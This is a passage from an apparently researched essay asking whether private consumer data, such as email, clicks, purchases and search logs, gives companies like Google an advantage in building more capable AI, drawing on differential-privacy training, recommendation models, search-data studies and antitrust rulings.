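Google's Gboard keyboard shows that a company can train useful models on private text from a mass-market product. But next-word suggestion is a narrow task, and the models have to be small enough to train on a phone. Google also pre-trained them on public data, so the private typing refined models that had already learned the language.

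### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 13 trillion tokens of Web pages, code, scientific articles and similar text. The project therefore tested the method on ordinary training data, without using anyone's email.

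VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To check for memorization, the researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted near matches as well as exact ones. Every earlier model in Google's Gemma family had repeated some passages, but the researchers found no repeats from VaultGemma.

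The protection made the model much less capable. The table compares the scores, in percent, of VaultGemma, which has the protection, with those of a Google model of similar size without it and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
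| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that it performs about as well as models trained without privacy protection about five years earlier. Privacy does not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct and found a smaller gap. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43 percent, Gemma 3 52 percent and GPT-2 28 percent. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2.

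The drawback of training with differential privacy is clearer in the amount of computation it takes. Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, or 53 trillion tokens in total, which is about four passes through the data. This took about 3 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind used less than twice that to train Chinchilla, which has 70 times as many parameters.

The batches had to be huge to dilute the noise. At VaultGemma's settings, the total noise in one step is about 4 percent of the largest possible average change. If the same noise were added to a batch of 1,000 sequences, the total would be about 19 times the largest possible average change. Training adds noise to every parameter, so a bigger model receives more in total.

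McKenna and colleagues measured this trade-off on models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, trained at 18 levels of noise. For a budget of 10²² operations, they estimated that the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. They also found a limit on useful computation that ordinary scaling laws lack. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations brings little or no improvement.

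VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model of its kind in late 2026. Some researchers have turned to less demanding ways of using private text. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) starts from a large model that can already complete code and applies differential privacy only while adapting it to private code. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the standard method protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, whereas users of an online service see only its outputs. Protecting only the outputs might be less demanding, but it would not help if someone stole or published the model.

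### Whether more users make up for the noise

A defender of the consumer-data argument can reply that the largest companies are best placed to meet these demands. Doubling the number of people in a batch halves the noise in the average, and only a company with very many users can fill huge batches without using the same people's data too often. McKenna and colleagues suggested that training a one-billion-parameter model well could take data from one billion people, with a generous ε of about 10. Gmail has more than two billion users, according to ABP Live's *Gmail Users Have A New Problem* (2026), so Google could meet that requirement, unlike a small email company.

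The reply is correct but incomplete, because differential privacy changes how useful the private text is for training. The number of people matters more than the amount of text each has written. McKenna and colleagues assumed one sequence of 512 tokens per person. Two billion Gmail users would then supply about one trillion tokens, or 0.25% of the 400 trillion that Educating Silicon estimates Gmail holds. Google could use more of each person's mail, but it would have to keep the combined influence of that mail on the model within the same limit.

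VaultGemma avoided this restriction by protecting each sequence separately, which would work poorly for a mailbox. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A divorce or an illness may come up in hundreds of emails. If ten sequences concern the same matter, the guarantee for all ten weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 20, which allows them to change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 500 million. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together when it comes from identifiable users.

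The more important comparison is with a laboratory that has no private mail and trains on public text without adding noise. McKenna and colleagues compare their one-billion-parameter example with an ordinary scaling law, under which the recommended size is about 20 billion parameters. A company that pre-trained only on protected email would therefore fall far behind a rival that used the Web.

A company would do better to pre-train on public text and then adapt the model to private mail under differential privacy, as Google did on a small scale with Gboard. McKenna and colleagues note that a model trained this way can perform well on the task it was adapted for. The company could plausibly get a better assistant for office work, but not necessarily a model that is better at unfamiliar problems.

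*No, AI hasn't run out of data*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, makes a broader case for private data. OpenMined estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01 percent of the world's data, but that total includes data of every kind, most of which is probably nothing like useful text. Its best examples are health records and laboratory results, which belong mainly to hospitals, research institutes and patients. These examples support the view that private data is valuable, but a company that runs an email service has no particular advantage in obtaining such records.

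### What the companies promise

According to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), Microsoft says it does not train the foundation models behind its AI products on anything people create in Microsoft 365, including Outlook email and Teams messages. It does use consumer data from Bing, MSN and the consumer version of its Copilot assistant. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reaffirms Privacy Commitments as AI and Data Concerns Grow* says the exclusion for Microsoft 365 also covers home users. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, leaving its owner, Meta, no readable copies to train on.

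Google's promise has more exceptions. In *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), Google says it does not train its foundation models, including Gemini, on personal emails, but its help page about Gemini in Gmail and other Workspace apps adds "without permission". Users can give permission by turning on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini or Google Search look through their email and photos to answer questions.

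In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google executive in charge of the Gemini app, said that Google does not train directly on a user's inbox or photo library. It trains on what he described as limited information, such as prompts and Gemini's replies, after filtering or obscuring personal details. He gave the example of asking Gemini for his car's number plate, which it found in a photo.

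According to Google's help page on connecting apps to Search, Google trains its generative models on summaries and excerpts of the emails that Search accesses, and on inferences from them. If an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the entire email. Google says it takes steps to reduce the personal information before training. Disconnecting Gmail later does not delete what Search has already saved, and Google can still train on it.

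According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the setting that lets Google train on saved chats also controls Gemini's access to Workspace, so turning it off disconnects Gmail.

Google has also loosened its terms over time. In November 2024, it said that it did not train its foundation models on Gmail or on what people type into Search (Axios, *What Google's AI knows about you*, 2024). Google now says on its help page that it trains generative models on people's questions in Search. In October 2026, Sood reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos data for ads* that a new exception allows personalized advertising based on email that users have connected to certain services. Google still leaves Gmail disconnected by default, so how much private email it can train on depends on how many people connect it and what they then ask.

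## Models trained on clicks, views and purchases

Companies train on private messages only under tight restrictions, but they have trained on clicks, views and purchases for years. The resulting models are the most direct test of the data-scale hypothesis, because the behavioural records are themselves the training set. If enough records of what people do could produce general intelligence, the largest of these models should show some general ability beyond choosing the next video or advertisement.

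### How a click becomes a token

A language model works with a fixed list of tokens, often about 100,000. A large platform has billions of videos, posts and products and adds more every minute, so its engineers first have to decide what to use as tokens.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave each item its own token and arranged each person's history as a sequence that alternates between items and what the person did with them. At each item, the model predicts the person's action, and the platform uses these predictions to rank what it might show. A second version predicts the next item, which narrows billions of possibilities to a shortlist.

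Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, instead spells each video with three tokens. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the method:

1. Other AI models convert a video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five sample frames into a set of numbers. Training moves two videos closer together if the same people tend to like both.
2. Software sorts the videos into clusters (8,192 of them in one version), and the number of a video's cluster becomes its first token.
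3. The software subtracts the cluster's centre from the video's numbers and sorts what remains into new clusters, which gives the second token. Repeating this step gives the third.

Similar videos tend to share their first token, so what the model learns about one cookery video helps it predict others. To recommend a video, the model takes a person's history and predicts three tokens in turn. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the video's probability is one in a thousand and the total error is 6.9. Training lowers this error, as it does for text. Kuaishou then adds reinforcement learning, because a model trained only to predict past viewing will imitate the older system that chose what people saw.

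### Meta's 1.5-trillion-parameter model

The largest model that Zhai and colleagues built had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than most language models, but a recommendation model's count includes a lookup table with a list of numbers for every item. A table with 512 numbers for each of ten billion items would have about five trillion parameters. The network that combines those numbers is far smaller.

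Meta's older recommendation models had stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The new ones kept improving as Meta spent more computation on them, and for ranking the researchers fitted this formula:

error = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln *C*

*C* is the computation used per day of training, in units of 10¹⁵ operations. The error is measured relative to that of a model that always guesses the average rate. Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 0.012. Zhai and colleagues considered a fall of 0.001 significant, and wrote that it generally improves Meta's headline measures of use by about 0.5 percent. The pattern held over a thousandfold range of computation. At the top of that range, a year of training would use roughly as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

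In live tests, the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4 percent and its main consumption measure by 4.4 percent. These are large gains, because hundreds of people had refined the system it was tested against over several years.

Another comparison supports part of the consumer-data argument. The researchers had different models shortlist 100 items and checked whether each list included the item the person went on to choose. The full model's list included it 36.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for a version that used only the content of the items. Meta's behavioural records therefore contain a lot of information that a rival could not get by studying the posts. But this information is about who likes what, and the formula above measures only how well a model predicts that.

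### Advertising, video and payments since 2025

Meta has since built GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which learns from how people respond to ads and ordinary posts. According to Meta (2025), GEM raised ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of parameters in lookup tables and billions in the network itself. Meta trains it on several thousand of the newest chips and used four times as much computation in August 2026 as a year earlier.

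Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the part of the system that models each person's history improves in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used, with "no signs of saturation". That is good for Meta's advertising business, but each equal improvement takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Meta also found that histories mixing views, clicks and purchases worked better than histories of a single kind of action.

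Kuaishou's results show that extra behavioural data can quickly become less useful. The company trains OneRec on about 18 billion examples a day, or 54 billion tokens. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 billion examples, which is about 13 hours of data. The model kept improving beyond 100 billion examples, but much more slowly. The largest of the four models in Kuaishou's report had only 2.6 billion parameters, and a bigger one might make better use of the data. With OneRec handling a quarter of requests, people spent 0.54 percent more time in Kuaishou's main app and 1.24 percent more in its lighter version.

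*Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters* says that extending each person's history to between 10,000 and 100,000 items generally improves recommendations, although using such long histories is expensive. A platform with ten years of records on its users therefore has an advantage that a newcomer cannot quickly match.

Card companies have applied the same approach to spending. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model trained on about six billion transactions made by 30 million cardholders between September 2020 and November 2022, an average of 200 each. The model predicts the merchant, place, category and amount of the next purchase, and helps detect abnormal behaviour. It has three layers and probably only a few million parameters, not counting its lookup tables. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes another Visa model, trained on billions of transactions, whose uses are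 also limited to payments.

Scaling up doesn't always help in this field. *CADENCE* (2026) reviews a transaction model called PRAGMA, which was tested on predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month. The gain was modest and hardly changed when the model was made a hundred times larger. Adding a model already trained on text made essentially no difference either.

None of these systems has shown ability in an unrelated field. Meta passes what GEM has learned to hundreds of other models, but all of them choose advertisements. OneRec outputs only video tokens, so it can't write a sentence or answer a question. This is partly because nobody designed these models to do anything else. A fairer test is whether behavioural records make a language model more capable, but it helps to know first how much a model can learn from a click.

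### How much information a click carries

Zhai and colleagues pointed out that large platforms process far more tokens in a day than the 300 billion GPT-3 processed in its entire training. But a token that records whether someone clicked usually carries much less information than a token of text.

An impression is one showing of an item to one person. If *p* is the probability of a click, the average information in the result, in bits, is

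H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.02, the two terms are 0.113 and 0.029, so an impression carries about 0.14 bits. The figure is low because people usually don't click, which is easy to predict. For text, a language model's error of 1.8 on the −log *p* measure used earlier equals 1.8 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.6 bits, per token.

A trillion impressions therefore carry about 141 billion bits, about as much information as 54 billion tokens of text. That is roughly 0.1% of Inkling's training set. A platform that showed people a trillion items a day would take a little over two years to collect as much information as the whole set contains.

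This understates the data if the model also learns which video a person watched. Three OneRec tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192, could carry up to 39 bits. In practice they carry much less, because some videos are far more popular than others and the platform has already narrowed the choice by deciding what to show.

The larger problem is that information in this sense means unpredictability, which is different from usefulness. A trillion coin tosses carry a trillion bits, seven times as much as the impressions, but a model could learn almost nothing from them. Much of the 2.6 bits in a token of text is also unpredictability of this kind. The calculation therefore cannot show whether a bit from the impressions is as useful as a bit from text.

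Predicting text takes facts and reasoning, but predicting whether someone will click on an advertisement for shoes takes knowledge of that person's tastes and perhaps of when they last bought a pair. Purchases can also reflect plans and facts about the world. For example, people who buy a tent often buy a sleeping bag next. A model can learn from sales records that the two go together, but many web pages explain why.

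### YouTube starts with a language model

YouTube's experience suggests that general training helps recommendation. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted models from Google's Gemini 1.5 family to recommend videos. They gave each video a short series of tokens, much as Kuaishou does, and added these to the language model's vocabulary. They then continued pre-training on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples were watch histories, with details such as each video's channel and how much of the video the person watched. The other half linked the video tokens to titles, descriptions and transcripts. Finally, they trained the model to predict the next video a person would click on.

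To see what each stage contributed, they trained four versions of a model that uses 900 million parameters at a time. The table shows how often each version's ten suggestions included the correct video on the day after the training data ended.

| Starting point | Without the 260-billion-token stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pre-trained language model | 0.23 | 0.28 |

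Starting from a language model helped in both cases, but by only 0.01 after the extra stage. He et al. suggest that the benefit comes from understanding language or from a more general skill at processing sequences, but they did not test which. Either way, ability learned from general text helped the model predict behaviour.

PLUM also needed less behavioural data. It trained on about 250 million examples a day, while YouTube's best existing model for the same job trained on several billion. The PLUM paper attributes this to putting most of the parameters in the network instead of in lookup tables. In live tests, adding PLUM's suggestions raised views of long videos by 0.80 percent and of YouTube's short videos by 0.39 percent, compared with taking extra suggestions from the existing model. So even in recommendation, where behavioural records matter most, a better method made up for having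 far fewer examples.

The experiment did not test whether the watch histories improved the model's general language abilities. The team ran standard language tests during the extra stage to check for "degradation of general language capabilities", and they report no improvement.

### Centaur

Psychologists have provided a better test of what a language model can learn from human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The choices are written out in ordinary language, along with the instructions each participant received. In one type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have to work out which pays better.

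The researchers used this data to adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called the result Centaur. They kept Llama's parameters unchanged and trained an additional set 0.15 percent as large. They calculated the error only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people chose and not how the instructions were worded. Training took about five days on a single chip.

The table gives the average −log *p* of people's actual responses, so lower is better. The last column is for models psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

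| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three options, a number not in the training data | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law-school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama. The last row is the most relevant to general ability, because Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. But Centaur had to predict people's answers, including their mistakes, and a model can get better at that without getting better at logic.

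In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. Binz and colleagues counted this as a success because human participants had shown the same pattern, but it would be a weakness in a system meant to reason about anything.

Critics have mostly disputed the claim that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known decision task, without training them on it. These models came close to Centaur's accuracy in predicting people's choices, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that matching people's behaviour is no evidence that a model thinks as people do, since very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. *Not Even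 Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, and would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity.

Another objection is that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can and respond with superhuman speed (Science, 2025). Some researchers also suspect that it relies on statistical shortcuts, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. For instance, if a participant has chosen the same slot machine ten times running, a model can easily predict the next choice without understanding the game.

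Even if Centaur's supporters are right, its success would give the consumer-data argument little support. Binz and colleagues built Psych-101 from publicly available results, and its 254 million tokens are tiny by pre-training standards. Each choice comes with a full description of the problem the person was trying to solve, which a log of clicks lacks.

### Whether behavioural records improve general reasoning

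No published experiment appears to have shown that adding clicks, watch histories or purchases to a language model's training made it better at general reasoning. Kuaishou has come closest to looking for such an effect, because it wants its recommendation models to reason about what people like.

Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained only on sequences of items "cannot unlock the reasoning ability on its own". Such a model learns which videos tend to follow which, but its data doesn't include people's reasons for choosing them. The company therefore added text about the videos and examples of reasoning from other fields. At first, models that wrote out their reasoning recommended no better than models that answered directly. OneReason did better after Kuaishou taught it more thoroughly what the video tokens meant and gave it carefully structured examples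 of reasoning about people's interests, so this improvement also came from language.

Kuaishou says only that the eight-billion-parameter OneReason maintains its abilities on general tests compared with Qwen3-8B, a general language model of the same size. The earlier *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) similarly aimed to limit how much general knowledge a model forgets as it learns to recommend, and said that "a significant gap remains" between recommendation systems and general intelligence.

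Centaur is the closest thing to positive evidence. After training on human choices, it did about as well as before on a collection of general machine-learning tests, and better on some of them. Binz and colleagues ran these tests to check that Centaur had not got worse. The gains on a few of the tests could be chance, or could come from practice with the many written problems in Psych-101.

A proper test would give two identical language models the same amount of further training, one on text alone and the other with part of that text replaced by watch histories or purchases. Researchers would then compare the two models on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar problems. Google and Meta have everything they need to run this test, and they may have done so without publishing the results. A clear benefit would be commercially valuable, so they would have good reason to keep it secret, and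 the lack of published evidence does not rule it out.

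## Web search and the value of more user data

The best measurements of the value of extra behavioural data come from web search. The task is well defined, researchers can tell from the logs whether people found what they wanted, and Google's dominance gives regulators a reason to ask how much its data helps. If user data gives a company a lasting advantage anywhere, it should do so in web search.

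### How clicks improve a ranking

A search engine keeps an index, a database of Web pages. For each query, it retrieves the pages that look relevant and ranks them, using both the words on the pages and users' clicks. If most people who type a query skip the first result and settle on the third, the engine can move the third one up. It can also learn from the queries themselves, such as when someone misspells a word and then corrects it.

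For a common query, a search engine soon has all the clicks it needs. Suppose 30 percent of the people who see one page click on it and 20 percent click on another. Software that puts the page with more clicks first, and guesses when they tie, gets the order right about 70 percent of the time after ten people have seen each page. It is right about 95 percent of the time after 100 people have seen each, and almost never wrong after 1,000. Another million searches would make no difference to this pair. For a query that only three people have ever typed, the engine has few clicks to go on, although it can borrow clicks from similar queries.

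This effect is hard to measure from ordinary logs because common queries also tend to be easier. Almost everyone who types "facebook.com" wants the same page, so a search engine would do well on that query with hardly any data.

### An experiment at a small search engine

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025) by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of data about past searches, from everything it had down to 0.1 percent. It kept its algorithm and index fixed, so any difference between the answers to a query came from the data.

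The researchers sorted a week of German queries by how common they were and drew 1,000 from each of five groups.

| Group of queries | Average searches a week | Share of all searches | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
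| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

The last column comes mainly from human ratings. For 493 of the queries, people scored the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which engine produced them. On the three most common groups of queries, Cliqz did about as well as Google. On the two rarest groups, which account for 74 percent of searches, Cliqz's ratings dropped a lot and Google's dropped only slightly. The researchers saw the same pattern when they counted how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's.

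The way Cliqz removed data may exaggerate the loss for rare queries. It multiplied each click count by the fraction of data to be kept and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it even when 90 percent of the data was kept. If Cliqz had removed clicks at random, about nine in ten of those pages would have kept their click. However, Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and it cut every count in proportion, which avoids the random noise that a truly small dataset would have. Both of these choices make the estimated loss smaller.

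Klein and colleagues could not tell whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had had access to more than its own data. Cliqz announced soon after the experiment that it was closing. It had found a partial substitute for a large user base. Its browser and a Firefox extension recorded anonymized data about people's searches and clicks on any search engine, including Google.

### What an engine knows about the searcher

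In *Data Network Effects*, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) studied about 80 million Yahoo searches made by some 29 million users in July 2010. They counted a search as successful if the person's last click was on the top unpaid result. The success rate rose as more people searched for the same query, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Success also rose faster when Yahoo had longer search histories for the people searching. For queries that started the month with a success rate of 25 percent and had 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where users had long histories and by about 4.8 where they had short ones. A likely reason is that a click from a user with a long history shows which kind of person the page suits. If programmers and travellers both search for "java", an engine that can tell them apart can learn a good ranking for each group rather than compromise on one for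 both.

This supports the consumer-data argument better than a count of searches does. Google can combine data about a person from several services, and Schaefer and Sapi suggested that this might be extremely valuable.

The evidence is weaker than Klein's, though, because nobody assigned the histories at random. Queries popular with heavy users may have improved for some other reason. The data was also a sample covering a single month, so the histories were very short, with about 4.8 searches counting as long and 2.8 as short. Schaefer and Sapi also cite work by Chiou and Tucker, who found no sign that results got worse when search engines kept personal data for less time. The later version of the Yahoo study, *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, refers more cautiously to "potential complementarities".

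### Bing with Google's data

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated what would happen if Microsoft's Bing had Google's clicks and queries. They took 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and followed them for the next year. The audience for a query can change over that time. People who search for a news event on the first day, for instance, may click more than those who only want to check the date later. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicking that came from a change in the top result. They fitted this formula:

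click rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here *n* is the number of earlier searches for the query, β is 0.0056 and θ is 0.9458. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic and each doubling of the data would add the same amount to the click rate. With the fitted values, going from one earlier search to ten raises the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2.0 points, but takes 9,000 additional searches instead of nine.

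By one estimate, Google's data would raise the share of all Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

To test whether better results would win users, the researchers ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop search users. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. A third of those who switched then chose to stay, and two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. For some participants, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results. These people noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

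Allcott and colleagues predicted that sharing Google's data would leave Google's share of US desktop searches unchanged at 88.9 percent. They predicted that making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose a search engine would lower Google's share by about 15 percentage points.

The researchers call the data-sharing estimate speculative because it requires strong assumptions. One is that more search data affects clicks only by changing which results the engine shows and in what order. The estimate also extrapolates from new queries to popular ones, though they think the formula's good fit makes this less of a concern. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

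### Why the studies disagree

Klein and colleagues concluded that competition in search requires data sharing, though sharing is probably not enough. Allcott and colleagues concluded that sharing would hardly matter. They disagree mostly about what the measurements imply, since Allcott and colleagues put a higher value on data than Schaefer and Sapi did. On their curve, going from one search to 5,000 raises the click rate by 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 points in Schaefer and Sapi's Yahoo study.

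Much of the difference comes from the sizes of the two search engines. Cliqz had so few users that most of its searches were for queries it saw about once a week. Bing sees the same queries far more often, and about 39 percent of its searches are for queries that people make fewer than 100 times a year. Bing has therefore already collected the most valuable part of the data. A new company would be closer to Cliqz's position.

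The studies also measured different outcomes. Allcott's main result concerns market share, which barely changes because most Google users never try Bing and so would not notice an improvement. For a company trying to build the most capable system, the change in quality matters more. The gain of 1.3 points is an average, so gains on rare queries could be larger. The estimate also leaves out the effect of users' search histories, which Schaefer and Sapi found to be important.

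### What the American court found

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and Mehta found that these deals denied rivals the users, and so the data, they needed to improve.

Mehta's findings on scale are the strongest official support for the consumer-data argument. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing would in more than 17 years. Of the 3.7 million distinct query phrases compared, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

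The comparison of phrases is the most informative, because Cliqz fell behind on rare queries. The 17-year figure means that Google collects data about 16 times as fast as Bing. On a nearly logarithmic curve, each doubling of data improves quality by roughly the same amount, so a 16-fold difference in volume, or four doublings, produces only a moderate difference in quality.

The ruling and Allcott's estimates can both be right. Mehta had to decide whether Google's contracts had harmed competition, and he could do that without estimating how much more data would improve Bing. Mehta and Allcott's team both drew on Google's internal finding that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Mehta took this as a sign of monopoly power, while Allcott and colleagues took it as a sign that users respond weakly to quality.

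Mehta and Allcott's team differ more on the strength of the feedback loop between users and data. Mehta treated it as a serious barrier to new competitors, while in the team's simulations it increased the effect of other policies on market share by only about 1 percent.

### Orders to share the data

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its index and the records of user behaviour behind some of its ranking models, and to supply them with search results. The order took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that by late May a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the tests for who qualifies, so Google had not yet had to hand over any data.

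Google has appealed against both the ruling and the order, and filed its last brief in October (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). It argues that AI companies such as OpenAI should get nothing in any case, because their products did not exist in the period the case covered. The government wants the appeals court to consider going further and banning payments for default placement (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

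Meanwhile, the two sides are still arguing over the details in the trial court, where Google has objected that the government's proposals go beyond the order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In November the technical committee told Mehta that Google could supply search results to generative AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to keep a chatbot's answers accurate and up to date (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

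The European Union has gone further on AI. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines, and a binding decision of 16 July 2026 specifies how. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

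Few competitors had taken up Google's earlier offer, and Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) attributes this to a lack of detail and restrictive licences. The offer had left out 90 to 100 percent of unique queries (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). The final decision went against Google on this point (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

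Even so, competitors will get less than Google has. Google must remove unusually long queries and those that contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. It will not share anyone's search history. These rules protect privacy, but they also exclude some of the rare queries that helped Cliqz most and the histories that made Yahoo learn faster. Training on private email involves a similar conflict, since unusual text is often both the most informative and the easiest to trace to a person.

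The European Commission also forbids recipients from training general-purpose AI models on the data. A chatbot company may use the data to find better pages for its chatbot to read, but not to make the underlying model more capable. The measure therefore will not show whether search logs help build general intelligence.

Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September, arguing that it puts users' privacy at risk. DuckDuckGo, a search company that emphasizes privacy, considers the safeguards sound (Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026)). Google has also asked the court to suspend the order (CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order*). It has meanwhile set up a programme to license its search data, with samples available from 16 November (Search Engine Journal's *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*).

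### From search to general intelligence

Diminishing returns in search do not refute the data-scale hypothesis. The scaling laws for text also show that each addition of data helps less than the last, yet language models became far more capable as developers trained them on more text. A company can accept small gains if it has enough data and computing power, and if the gains extend to many kinds of task.

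Defenders can also argue that measuring one task at a time misses the main benefit of more data. Schaefer and Sapi cite the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, who argue that the value of data depends on what the whole system learns. A system might need little more data to rank pages for common queries but much more to do something harder. Returns could then diminish on each task while the range of tasks kept growing, which is roughly how language models have developed.

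The search studies cannot test that possibility, because they measured only whether people got better search results, not whether an engine with more clicks became better at mathematics or at planning a project. Search logs could have that effect only if they contained information about those tasks. The queries cover almost every subject, but a click records only which page someone chose. The explanation or proof is on the page, which other companies can usually read too.

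More data clearly helped with rare queries, by supplying records of people who had already made the same search or a similar one. Rare queries are the closest thing in search to an unfamiliar problem, but general intelligence also requires coping with problems for which there is no such record.

A model that understands language well may offer another way to handle rare queries. In his 2025 opinion, Mehta described RankEmbed, a Google ranking model with a strong understanding of language. Google trained it on one hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models had used, and it gave better results, especially on rare queries. It still learned partly from search logs, so user data still had value. But Bing collects about a sixteenth as much data as Google, so it could probably collect as much as RankEmbed used.

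## Google and Gemini

The consumer-data argument is strongest for Google because it runs the dominant search engine, Gmail, Android and YouTube, and builds Gemini, a family of frontier models. Satya Nadella, chief executive of its competitor Microsoft, testified in the search trial that Google's dominance in search gives it an advantage in AI (Fortune, 2023).

People who argue that consumer data could put Google first often treat three advantages as one: its records of what its users do, its access to other people's web pages, and its ownership of YouTube. Rivals cannot see the records, but they can read most web pages and watch any public video. Evidence that Google benefits from one of these advantages is weak evidence about the other two.

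### What went into Gemini

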